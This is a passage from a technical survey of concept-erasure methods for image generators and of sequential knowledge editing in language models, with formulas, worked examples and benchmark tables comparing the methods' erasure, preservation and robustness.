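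Training repeatedly adjusts $c'$ to keep the original model's prediction for it close to both the original and edited models' predictions for the concept's name. Li and colleagues expect this to bring $c'$ near the centre of a group of related words, so that moving the edited model away from it affects all of them. The new training goal lowered the success rate of one standard attack from 76.05 to 26.06 per cent against ESD and from 64.79 to 5.63 per cent against AdvUnlearn.

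To protect other concepts, AEGIS pulls the weights back toward their original values, but removes the part of the pull that would undo the erasure. If the erasing step is $(1, 0)$ and the pull is $(-0.5, 1)$, the pull becomes $(0, 1)$. AEGIS therefore doesn't need a collection of images to preserve, which could be biased or reintroduce the concept.

The AEGIS comparison uses a single attack, and a model that resists one attack may not resist another. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, five prompt-based attacks recovered Van Gogh's style from an AdvUnlearn model at most 2 per cent of the time, but a sixth attack succeeded 44 per cent of the time.

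### Erasing with the help of images

Even a long list of words may not cover every way a concept can look. The Co-Erasing method therefore added reference images to the text prompts. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), this erased complex concepts better, but the model could also pick up the shape, pose or background in the images and suppress unrelated things that shared those features. Erasing guns, for example, should not also suppress cameras.

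TICoE, the method Li, Xiong and colleagues propose, has a language model write varied descriptions of the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". It then trains on random weighted averages of their encodings, with weights that are never negative and sum to one, so the averages stay within the range of the descriptions. It also encodes the reference images at several scales, to help separate the concept from things that look like it, and then applies ESD's subtraction. They report more precise erasure than text-only and image-assisted methods. They also introduce a test of whether the model can still generate things with a similar shape or setting, which the usual tests on everyday scenes mostly miss.

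VisualErase takes its goal from pairs of images. For each picture in Van Gogh's style, an image editor makes a realistic version with the same scene and layout. For a celebrity it substitutes an invented face, and for nudity it adds clothing. Let $z^{\text{src}}$ be the latent of the original picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ that of the edited one. The training adds noise to the original in the usual way:

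$$z_t = a_t\,z^{\text{src}} + s_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $a_t$ and $s_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise. A noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ implies that the clean picture is $(z_t - s_t\hat\epsilon)/a_t$. Setting this equal to $z^{\text{ref}}$ and solving for $\hat\epsilon$ gives the goal:

$$g = \frac{z_t - a_t\,z^{\text{ref}}}{s_t}$$

For example, if $a_t = 0.8$, $s_t = 0.6$, $z^{\text{src}} = 1$, $z^{\text{ref}} = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the noisy value is 0.92, and the goal is about 0.87 instead of the true noise of 0.2. A network that predicts 0.87 will turn the noisy Van Gogh into the realistic picture. Training applies this goal both with the prompt and with an empty one, because if the change were tied to the prompt, the rest of the network could still produce the style. Another term keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures the same as before training.

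Xiang and colleagues compared methods for erasing Van Gogh's style by testing the edited models on ordinary prompts. The CLIP score in the table measures how well the images match those prompts, and higher is better.

| | Recognised as Van Gogh (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited** | 76.0 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| **ESD** | 2.0 | 14.5 | 25.9 |
| **Concept Ablation** | 12.0 | 14.0 | 26.5 |
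| **AdvUnlearn** | 0.0 | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| **STEREO** | 0.0 | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| **VisualErase** | 0.0 | 14.7 | 26.5 |

Concept Ablation preserves everyday pictures best but leaves the most of Van Gogh's style, while STEREO removes the style but worsens FID the most. VisualErase does well at both preservation and removal. The most successful of seven attacks recovered the concept in 0 per cent of cases for Van Gogh, 8 per cent for the singer Taylor Swift and 0.1 per cent for nudity. However, these results come from the method's own developers, who tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and also built the attack that is most effective against the other methods. VisualErase also needs suitable image pairs for each concept (1,000 for Van Gogh, made from 100 pictures), whereas ESD needs only a name.

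### Choosing the denoising steps

ESD trains on randomly chosen denoising steps, but a diffusion model sets the outlines of the main regions in the early steps and fills in detail later. *TRCE* (2025), which targets malicious content, therefore steers the early steps toward safe predictions. In *SDErasure* (ICLR 2026), Miao, Fang and colleagues argue that the important steps differ between concepts, and that treating all concepts alike produces odd-looking images for prompts about the erased concept and worse images for unrelated prompts.

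SDErasure finds the important steps with a diffusion classifier, which recognises a concept by how much its name helps the network predict the noise. It concentrates training on those steps, with or without an anchor concept, and adds a term that preserves the early steps. Miao and colleagues report that FID fell from 9.51 to 6.74 while the target concept was still effectively gone. FID depends on the images compared, so these values are weak evidence of how SDErasure would rank in the table above.

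### Newer generators

Most of these methods were developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which predicts the noise in a picture. Newer generators such as Flux instead use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy picture. They may also lack the separate cross-attention layers that ESD-x trains.

The first difference is easy to handle, because ESD's subtraction also works on velocities. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an adaptation that uses this subtraction and replaces the restriction to cross-attention with a penalty on attention from the image to the words for the target concept. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in these models as reward optimisation. Formula-based edits have also been applied to them, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested theirs on both Stable Diffusion and Flux in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*.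 Erasers that change only the text encoder are the easiest to transfer, as long as the new generator uses the same encoder. Lee and colleagues could therefore reuse theirs in Flux without more training.

Autoregressive image generators need a larger change because they build a picture token by token, much as a language model writes text. ESD corrects one denoising step at a time and does not account for how the concept builds up over the whole process. *Obliviate* (2026) extends erasure to autoregressive generators by training on the full sequence of tokens the model produces for a picture, so the correction covers how earlier tokens lead to later ones.

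## Changing the link between words and images by formula

The erasers described so far train the image network to draw something else when given the target's name. A second family leaves the network's ability to draw unchanged and instead changes how words affect the image, by editing the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. If these matrices mapped the vectors for "Van Gogh" and "art" to the same keys and values, the rest of the network could not distinguish the two words.

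### Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, make this change with a formula. Their method, UCE, takes two lists of words, one to redirect and one to preserve. Let $W$ be one of the matrices, $c$ the vector for a target concept, $v$ the output it should now have, and $p$ the vector for a word whose output should stay the same. For an erased artist, $v$ is the output that $W$ gives for an anchor concept such as "art". The new matrix $W'$ minimises

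$$\sum_c \|W'c - v\|^2 + \sum_p \|W'p - Wp\|^2$$

This is the least-squares idea that MEMIT uses for facts, and it has the same kind of solution:

$$W' = \Big(\sum_c v\,c^\top + \sum_p W p\,p^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_c c\,c^\top + \sum_p p\,p^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

MEMIT preserves the matrix's outputs on average over sample text, whereas UCE lets the user choose which words to protect. TIME, an earlier method for editing image models, only penalized changes to the matrix in general, so an edit that made the model show more doctors as women could also make it show more teachers as women.

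When a name has several tokens, UCE redirects the last token. For nudity, it uses the output for an empty prompt instead of an anchor. The formula can also make pictures of a profession less skewed toward one gender by adding some of the output for "female" or "male" to $v$.

In the ten-class object test on which ESD-u had done poorly, UCE cut recognition of the erased object to an average of 2.6 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for ESD-u. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 79.8 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent for ESD-u, even without a list of words to preserve. UCE removed nudity about as well as ESD-x, which also changes only cross-attention, but less well than ESD-u. UCE remains a common baseline, and *PIU* (2026) tests it on a generator that draws faces from an encoded identity instead of a name.

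### Why the preserved words matter

A small example shows what the second list does. Let $W$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that every word's output equals its vector. The target is $(1, 0)$, its new output is $(0, 1)$, and the one preserved word is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The formula gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0.64 & 0.48\\ 1.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.64 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1.33\\ 1 & -0.33\end{pmatrix}$$

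This matrix meets both requirements exactly, but it now maps the word $(0, 1)$, which is on neither list, to about $(1.33, -0.33)$. The preserved word is 0.8 times the target plus 0.6 times $(0, 1)$. Since the edit changes the target's output but keeps the preserved word's output fixed, the output for $(0, 1)$ has to change to compensate. In this example $(0, 1)$ is also the anchor's vector, so "Van Gogh" now produces what "art" used to, and "art" produces something new.

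One can add $(0, 1)$ to the preserved list, but three constraints cannot all hold in two dimensions. The formula then sends the target to $(0.32, 0.68)$, the first preserved word to $(0.40, 1.00)$ and the anchor to $(0.24, 0.76)$. This distorts the anchor much less, but the erasure is only about two-thirds complete, and the first preserved word, which was exactly right before, has moved. Real word vectors have hundreds of entries, so a handful of constraints need not conflict, but a thousand probably will.

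Gandikota and colleagues tested this scale by erasing some of 1,000 artists and preserving the others. With 100 erased, the quality of everyday pictures barely fell (FID was 15.09, against 14.49 for the unedited model). With 500 erased, FID rose to 72.40. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good images of any kind.

The ratio of preserved to erased concepts probably matters too. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used UCE to erase 100 artists while preserving only 100 others, and FID rose to 77.72. They also found that UCE damaged ordinary pictures once it erased more than ten celebrities while preserving 100. The setups differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but a model that can have 100 artists erased without serious damage when 900 are protected seems unable to when far fewer are.

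### RECE: erasing what the edit missed

UCE redirects the vectors on its list, but a different vector may still produce the old output. In the first version of the example, the new matrix sends $(0.25, 0.75)$ to $(1, 0)$, the same output the target gave before the edit.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use such vectors to continue the erasure. Their method, RECE, works as follows:

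1. Erase the concept with UCE.
2. Calculate the vector $c'$ whose outputs in the edited model come closest to those of the concept in the original.
3. Erase $c'$ with the same formula, and go back to step 2.

The second step minimises

$$\sum_i \|W_i^{\text{new}}c' - W_i^{\text{old}}c\|^2 + \lambda\|c'\|^2$$

over all the key and value matrices $W_i$. This also has a closed-form solution, so no step needs gradient training. The penalty with weight $\lambda$ keeps $c'$ short. Without it, erasing $c'$ made the model much worse at unrelated pictures, whereas erasing a vector of zeros would change nothing, so a short $c'$ is safer. Gong and colleagues ran three rounds for nudity, because later vectors no longer produced it and erasing them would only have done harm. For an artist's style they ran one.

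RECE took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE and about an hour for ESD, and changed 2.23 per cent of the image network's weights. On the usual benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a detector found 66 exposed body parts after RECE, compared with 186 after UCE and 646 in the unedited model. The improvement over UCE is smaller against attacks that can use the model's weights. Two of these still succeeded about 65 per cent of the time with RECE, compared with 80 per cent with UCE.

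The vector that the method derives from a word also seems to represent what the model usually draws for it, which can be narrower than what the word means. When Gong and colleagues gave the original model the prompt "nudity", a detector found 89 female body parts and one male body part in 60 images. On the benchmark, RECE reduced detections of female nudity from 204 to 8, but detections of male nudity only from 56 to 10.

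### MACE: up to a hundred concepts

Redirecting the target's own vector can also fail because the text encoder lets each word take in information from the words before it. By the time the prompt reaches cross-attention, other vectors carry part of the target too. Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy.

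MACE therefore begins with the surrounding words and treats the target separately:

1. **Attention refinement.** A least-squares formula like UCE's changes $W_K$ and $W_V$ so that the other words in a prompt about an airplane give the outputs they would give if the prompt said "sky". It makes no demand on the word "airplane" itself.
2. **One small module per concept.** For each target, MACE generates eight images, marks where the object appears in them, and trains the model to pay less attention to the target's name in those places. It leaves the matrices fixed and trains a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices, a technique known as LoRA.
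3. **Fusion.** A second least-squares formula finds one matrix that gives, for each concept's words, nearly the output that the concept's own module would give.

Training in the second step concentrates on the later part of denoising. Early on, a portrait of Bill Clinton is a vague face that could still become Bill Murray, so a change at that point could also affect images of other people named Bill.

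Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and kept 100 others, then added the parts of the method one by one. The figures show how often a face recogniser identified the person in the prompt.

| | Erased celebrities (%) | Kept celebrities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Unedited model** | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| **Attention refinement alone** | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| **With modules, combined by a weighted sum** | 0.1 | 32.2 |
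| **With modules, fused by formula** | 18.7 | 61.8 |
| **With fusion and a focus on later steps** | 4.3 | 84.6 |

So the closed-form refinement does little by itself here. The trained modules do most of the erasing, and the other two parts limit the damage. MACE's overall score still fell as the number of erased concepts rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues expect this to be a problem when erasing thousands.

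### Rotating weights instead of adding to them

UCE and RECE both add some correction $\Delta$ to a matrix. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that this is the wrong kind of change, because it alters the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them along with their directions. They tried three changes to the key and value matrices and looked at the model's pictures of a cat:

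- Halving all the weights, which changes only the lengths, made almost no difference.
- Rotating each column separately, which changes the angles between columns, badly damaged the pictures.
- Rotating all the columns together, which keeps the lengths and angles, changed what the picture showed.

They conclude that the directions carry the concept and that the angles hold the rest of the model's ability together. An eraser should therefore multiply $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $P$, which can rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them. With the vectors for targets, anchors and preserved words as the columns of $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$, the problem becomes

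$$\min_{P^\top P = I}\ \|PWC_1 - WC_*\|^2 + \|PWC_0 - WC_0\|^2$$

This is UCE's objective with a restriction on the answer, which makes it a classical orthogonal Procrustes problem. To solve it, one computes $M = W(C_*C_1^\top + C_0C_0^\top)W^\top$, takes its singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, and sets $P = UV^\top$.

In the two-dimensional example, the best $P$ is a reflection. It sends the target to about $(0.14, 0.99)$ and the preserved word to $(0.71, 0.71)$, so it nearly meets both requirements. The unlisted anchor keeps its length but goes to $(0.99, -0.14)$, almost exactly the target's old output, so "art" would now produce something close to a Van Gogh. $P$ has very little freedom in two dimensions, and Sun and colleagues also preserve an average over the words in a large set of ordinary captions. But the example shows that a good list of preserved words is still necessary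 when $P$ keeps lengths and angles.

When many concepts are erased at once, exact matches between targets and anchors conflict. Sun and colleagues then work with the subspaces that the targets and anchors span, and penalise any part of the transformed target subspace that lies outside the anchor subspace. They report erasing 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds, with better erasure and preservation than earlier editors. The cat experiment covers only one concept, so it is weak support for the general theory.

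Other methods keep the additive update but restrict the changes it can make. SPEED, for instance, allows only changes that don't alter the outputs for preserved concepts, as AlphaEdit does for facts.

### Changing activations instead of weights

The newest methods change activations, the vectors that layers pass to one another while the model generates an image, and leave all the weights unchanged. They can therefore switch an erasure on or off without producing a new model.

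Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a butterfly or a brick texture. For an activation $x$,

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. To find a concept's features, SAeUron compares each feature's share of the total activity in pictures with the concept and in pictures without it. During generation, it multiplies the selected features by a negative number whenever they are unusually active, and converts the result back into an activation. Objects needed only about two features each on average.

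On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, SAeUron removed the target style in 96.8 per cent of images, and a classifier still recognised the other styles 98.7 per cent of the time. UCE removed the target style slightly more often (98.4 per cent), but the classifier recognised the other styles only 60.2 per cent of the time. However, SAeUron's autoencoder was trained on activations from prompts that named the same styles and objects, though the test prompts were worded differently. Cywiński and Deja report lower accuracy on concepts that were not in its training data. SAeUron also makes generation take about 10 per cent longer. *SAEmnesia* (2025) builds on the idea by training the autoencoder with supervision.

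ActErase needs no autoencoder. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, run the model on one prompt with the concept and one without it, and compare the activations in the feed-forward layers. A mask $M$ marks the entries that matter more for the prompt with the concept. In later runs, ActErase replaces those entries with averages $x_{\text{avg}}$ recorded from the harmless prompt and keeps the others:

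$$x_{\text{new}} = M \odot x_{\text{avg}} + (1 - M) \odot x$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For several concepts, ActErase combines the masks and averages the replacements. The paper reports six exposed body parts on the 4,703 prompts, against 182 for UCE and 123 for ESD. The UCE and ESD counts match those Lu and colleagues had published for Stable Diffusion 1.4 for every body part, while ActErase ran on version 1.5. The comparison is therefore not like for like, although the difference in versions cannot explain so large a gap.

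*RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the problem that a concept shares features with its neighbours. An earlier method, CASteer, takes the difference between the average activations for prompts with and without the target as the target's direction, and subtracts that direction wherever it appears. When CASteer erased Sonic, the video-game hedgehog, it also turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. Wu, Lu and colleagues found that at the default setting CASteer intervened on 65 per cent of the activations it should have left alone and missed 21 per cent of the target's activations.

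RASteer also computes directions for the concepts to keep, and removes most of what the target's direction has in common with them. Suppose the target's direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a kept concept lies along $(1, 0)$. The overlap $o$ is the share of the target's squared length in the kept direction, here $0.36$. RASteer removes a fraction $1 - o = 0.64$ of the shared part, which leaves $(0.216, 0.8)$, or $d \approx (0.26, 0.97)$ after rescaling to length 1. It then changes each activation $x$ to

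$$x' = x - \beta\,\max(d^\top x,\ 0)\,d$$

With strength $\beta = 1$, the kept concept's activation $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.93, -0.25)$. Subtracting along the original direction would have given $(0.64, -0.48)$. Removing the shared part completely would protect the kept concept best, but Wu and colleagues found that this could leave the target recognisable.

They ran all the methods in one pipeline on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase nudity. The last two columns compare each edited model's everyday pictures with those of the unedited model. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look. Lower values are better in every column.

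| | What it changes | Exposed body parts | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unedited** | – | 612 | – | – |
| **UCE** | Weights | 130 | 72.0 | 0.618 |
| **MACE** | Weights | 100 | 27.3 | 0.474 |
| **RECE** | Weights | 83 | 17.4 | 0.380 |
| **SAeUron** | Activations | 372 | 17.5 | 0.359 |
| **CASteer** | Activations | 24 | 17.8 | 0.351 |
| **RASteer** | Activations | 13 | 17.5 | 0.304 |

Wu and colleagues, who ran this test, also developed RASteer. UCE's result is suspicious because its everyday pictures were the furthest from the unedited model's in this test but the closest in Gong and colleagues' comparison, with an FID of 1.82. Wu and colleagues' pipeline gives higher FID values for most methods, but that does not explain why UCE fell from first to last. Different settings, perhaps including the preserved words, seem a more likely explanation. SAeUron may have done poorly because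 it depends on what its autoencoder was trained on.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, handle shared features in the cross-attention values, with a calculation that resembles ROME's. For a target value $t$ and a matrix $B$ whose $m$ rows are the values of concepts to keep, their method, CARE, subtracts along

$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{m}B^\top B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

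The inverse weakens the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts use heavily, and a smaller $\gamma$ protects those concepts more. CARE erased Snoopy more completely than AdaVD, the method it builds on, and changed other pictures less. But when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey remained easier to recognise than with AdaVD.

### Who can undo the change

A company that runs the generator on its own servers can keep any of these methods in place, just as it can with a filter. Wu and colleagues consider reversibility an advantage because the company can add an erasure after a complaint and remove it later without managing several versions of the model.

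SAeUron, ActErase, RASteer and CARE all add code around an unaltered model, so anyone who downloads the model's public weights can leave out that code as easily as they can leave out Safe Latent Diffusion.

UCE, RECE, MACE and the orthogonal edits change the model's weights, so there is no separate safeguard that a user could leave out. This helps only if the user can't get the unedited weights. The unedited weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, on which researchers have tested most of these methods, have been public since 2022.

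## Changing one thing and nothing else

To measure specificity, a tester chooses a set $O$ of inputs whose outputs should not change, and counts how often the edited model $f'$ agrees with the original $f$:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{x \in O} \mathbf{1}\big[f'(x) = f(x)\big]$$

(For images, "agrees" usually means something looser, such as that a classifier still recognises the subject.) The score depends on what someone decides to include in $O$. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the usual assumption for image models, which is that the concepts to erase and the concepts to keep form two sets that don't overlap. It is much harder to sort pictures this way than to write two separate lists of names.

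### Where a concept ends

Whether a change to another artist's style counts as damage depends on how the target is defined. Maurice de Vlaminck, a French painter of the next generation, admired Van Gogh and took up his strong colours and thick strokes. If the target is whatever the model draws for Van Gogh's name, Vlaminck belongs in $O$, and any change to his pictures is damage. But if the target is the look itself, erasure is incomplete unless it also changes the Vlamincks closest to that look. When ESD-u removed parts of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other artists' styles, Gandikota and colleagues treated this as interference, but someone who wanted no picture that could pass for a Van Gogh might have considered it a more complete erasure.

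To erase a fictional character, a developer has to decide whether to erase the costume too. Someone who prompts for a child in a Superman suit at a birthday party isn't asking for Superman. But Superman is recognisable mostly by his suit, so a method that keeps the suit keeps much of the character, and one that removes it may also remove red capes from images of other people. A developer could reasonably use the emblem on the chest as the boundary, but the method would need examples from both sides of it, which the name "Superman" alone doesn't provide.

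Erasing nudity raises the same question about Michelangelo's *David* and anatomy textbook drawings. The usual benchmark counts exposed body parts with an automatic detector, so any statue it flags counts as a failure to erase. Specificity tests mostly use captions of everyday scenes, which seldom mention classical sculpture. A developer who tunes an eraser to these two scores therefore has some incentive to let it remove classical sculpture too, and would probably not notice that it had.

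The correct answer in each of these cases depends on the purpose of the erasure. A specificity score is informative only if the tester and the user agree on what the erasure should leave unchanged. Fact editing has the same problem with ripple effects. If an edit changes the location of the Space Needle, the tester has to decide whether the location of the World's Fair should change too.

### Neighbours and parent categories

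Even where the boundary is clear, erasers damage concepts just outside it, and the damage grows with the number of concepts erased. Tu and colleagues studied the effect on the parent category, or supertype. Erased celebrities are all people, so an eraser that suppresses the features of enough of them may also suppress features the model needs to draw any person. In their examples, Stable Diffusion's pictures for "person" got visibly worse as more celebrities were erased. With 30 concepts erased under "person" or "bird", models edited with several of the erasers, including MACE, no longer drew the parent category coherently.

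In the main test, they erased 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and four pornographic concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once, and kept 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects. The first four columns below show how often a classifier recognised the subject. The last column shows how well pictures of the parent categories matched their prompts (higher is better).

| | Erased celebrities (%) | Erased objects (%) | Kept celebrities (%) | Kept objects (%) | Parent categories (CLIP score) |
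|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ESD-x** | 1.7 | 15.4 | 3.4 | 52.5 | 23.6 |
| **ESD-u** | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 22.1 |
| **UCE** | 9.9 | 7.8 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 24.8 |
| **SPM** | 10.0 | 65.0 | 78.5 | 63.5 | 26.0 |
| **MACE** | 6.3 | 9.2 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| **SuPLoRA** | 7.5 | 4.2 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 26.1 |

SPM trains a small adapter for each concept, and SuPLoRA is Tu and colleagues' own method. ESD did very badly at keeping celebrities, but it was designed to erase one concept at a time. FMN scored 0 per cent on every erased celebrity and object because it ruined the model. It also scored 0 per cent on everything it should have kept, and its FID on everyday pictures was 407.6, compared with about 18 for UCE and MACE.

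The comparison omits the unedited model, so it ranks the erasers without showing how much each lost. In Lu and colleagues' test of MACE, which gives a rough baseline for celebrities, the unedited model produced a recognisable face 93.9 per cent of the time. This suggests that even SuPLoRA lost about ten points, although the two tests may not use the same people.

SuPLoRA protects the parent category by restricting the directions in which the weights can respond. Like MACE, it adds a product of two thin matrices to the key and value matrices, so that an input $h$ produces

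$$Wh + ABh$$

It then fixes $B$ and trains only $A$. The rows of $B$ are at right angles to the vectors that represent descriptions of the parent category. For example, if "bird" is the vector $(1, 0)$, $B$ can be $(0,\ 1)$. Then $Bh = 0$ for "bird", so training $A$ doesn't change its output. For "macaw" at $(0.8, 0.6)$, $Bh = 0.6$, so training can still change the output. One set of matrices serves all the birds on the erasure list, which saves storage. A language model groups the concepts by parent, so the method's boundary depends partly on that model's output.

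Less of the reported gain comes from this geometry than the derivation implies. The score for parent categories was 25.19 with ordinary training of both matrices, 26.08 with $B$ fixed at random values, and 26.21 with $B$ chosen at right angles to the parent. Most of the benefit to parent categories therefore seems to come from training only one matrix. The choice of directions mattered more for the celebrities to be kept, whose recognition was 79.1 per cent with ordinary training, 81.1 per cent with random $B$, and 83.4 per cent with $B$ at right angles.

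The other neighbour-aware erasers of 2026, such as RASteer and CARE, also give no guarantee for a neighbour that nobody listed.

### How edits accumulate in language models

In language models, the number of edits matters more than the number of listed neighbours. Ren and colleagues recount how researchers gradually noticed this. In 2023, Pinter and Elhadad warned that training a model for factual consistency could conflict with what it originally learned to do. In 2024, Yang, Sun and colleagues found that a few edits could make a model's text incoherent, and that some ROME edits made the model collapse, meaning that it could no longer answer anything sensibly. They linked the collapse to excessively large weight changes. Other groups found that edits harmed reasoning and question answering even when they changed as little as 1 per cent of the weights, or that edits amplified existing biases.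 One response was RECT, which sets the smallest entries of each weight change to zero.

Ren and colleagues then measured the decline more closely. They applied ZsRE edits one after another to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, let the model answer freely, and had a larger language model judge the answers. People checked 250 of its judgements and agreed with 96 per cent of them. The table gives efficacy, in per cent, after different numbers of edits.

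| | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MEND** | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **ROME** | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **MEMIT** | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| **AlphaEdit** | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 80 | 74 | 69 |

RECT ended at 5.8 per cent. A short test can miss this kind of failure, as MEMIT showed no sign of its later collapse during the first 500 edits. The failure also spreads to tasks unrelated to the edited facts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, averaged 53.5 per cent on five sets of mathematics problems before any edits. It averaged 50.7 per cent after ten ROME edits and solved none of the problems after 100.

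AlphaEdit is the exception. After 100 edits, the reasoning model still averaged 53.1 per cent in mathematics, and its average on three broader tests fell only from 54.2 to 52.9. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that weight editing consistently damages a model's core abilities is too strong given this result. Their claim that AlphaEdit's performance depends on the model and its settings is better supported. With sequential edits, AlphaEdit scored zero or nearly zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct at both settings they tried. On Llama 3.1, changing the strength of one penalty raised its efficacy on ZsRE from 37.2 to 66.7 per cent.

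### Fragile directions

Why should a small change to one matrix ruin arithmetic? Ren and colleagues' explanation starts from how unevenly a layer uses the directions available to it. They run the model on $n$ ordinary prompts, collect the layer's output for each, and split these outputs into perpendicular directions with a singular value decomposition. Each direction $k$ has a singular value $\sigma_k$, and the layer's usual activity along it is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the output by $c_k$ in that direction, the shift relative to the usual activity is

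$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100,000 prompts, the largest singular value was about 194 and the smallest about 0.0000034. The usual activity is therefore about 0.6 in the strongest direction and about 0.00000001 in the weakest. A shift of 0.01 is 1.6 per cent of the usual activity in the strongest direction, but more than 900,000 times the usual activity in the weakest. If $T$ successive edits all push the same way, the relative shift grows $T$ times, and later layers then receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

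The theory concerns only relative size. Ren and colleagues say that a weak direction may carry no meaning, that edits may not concentrate there, and that a large $R_k$ does not by itself imply the model will fail. They call the theory a hypothesis that others could still refute.

Their measurements partly support this. As edits accumulated, the layer's main directions moved. With ROME, the similarity between the ten strongest directions before and after editing was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, closely matching the fall in efficacy. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.96 after the full set. Over the course of editing, larger relative shifts also went with lower efficacy for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but not clearly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). These correlations are weak evidence of a cause, because both quantities would also change as edits accumulate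 if editing harmed the model in some other way.

Other figures in the study fit the theory badly. A single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit shifted 4,095 of the 4,096 directions in layer 5 by more than their usual activity, yet the three editors last for very different numbers of edits. A single MEND edit shifted at most 14 directions that much in any of the three layers measured, but MEND collapsed first. The average relative shift after one AlphaEdit edit was 339, but a single direction, whose relative shift was 1.38 million, accounts for nearly all of that average. Its singular value is about 57 million times smaller than the largest, and single-precision arithmetic resolves only about one part in 17 million. If the calculation ran at that precision, this weakest direction could be partly a rounding error. The gradual loss of the main directions seems a better guide to collapse than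 the most extreme values of $R_k$.

### Retrieval as a rival

If weight changes cause the damage, leaving the weights alone can avoid it. Ren and colleagues compared the editors with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a simple retrieval method that adds stored facts to the prompt. The table shows the results, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the full set of ZsRE edits. The last column covers questions that require using the new fact, for instance through a reversed relation or another name.

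| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Unrelated questions | Using the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unedited** | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| **AlphaEdit** | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| **WISE** | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| **SCR** | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

The unedited model answers only 14.3 per cent of the unrelated questions correctly, and AlphaEdit reduces this by about two-fifths, to 8.4 per cent. SCR had the best average across the measures in every comparison, including those with larger models and with whole events instead of single facts. The largest gap is in the last column, which agrees with the earlier finding that edited models can repeat a new fact but rarely build on it.

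SCR did not score highest on every measure. When Qwen3-14B received one edit at a time, ROME's efficacy was 68.5 per cent and SCR's was 49.3. Retrieval can also affect unrelated questions, because the search may put an irrelevant fact in the prompt. A stricter test checked whether answers to unrelated questions stayed word for word the same after a sequence of edits. SCR scored 46.0 per cent, WISE 67.2 and AlphaEdit 1.3. GRACE scored 100 per cent, but it almost never gives the new answer to a reworded question. SCR's efficacy also fell as the store grew, from 97 per cent with ten facts to 84.4 per cent with the full set, presumably because the search had more chances to pick the wrong fact.

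AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds to edit each fact and 0.83 seconds to answer each question, while SCR took almost no time to store a fact and 1.67 seconds to answer each question. At those rates, AlphaEdit uses less time overall once the model has answered about 17 questions for each edited fact, which a popular service would reach quickly. A company might still choose SCR and pay for the extra computation to get better answers.

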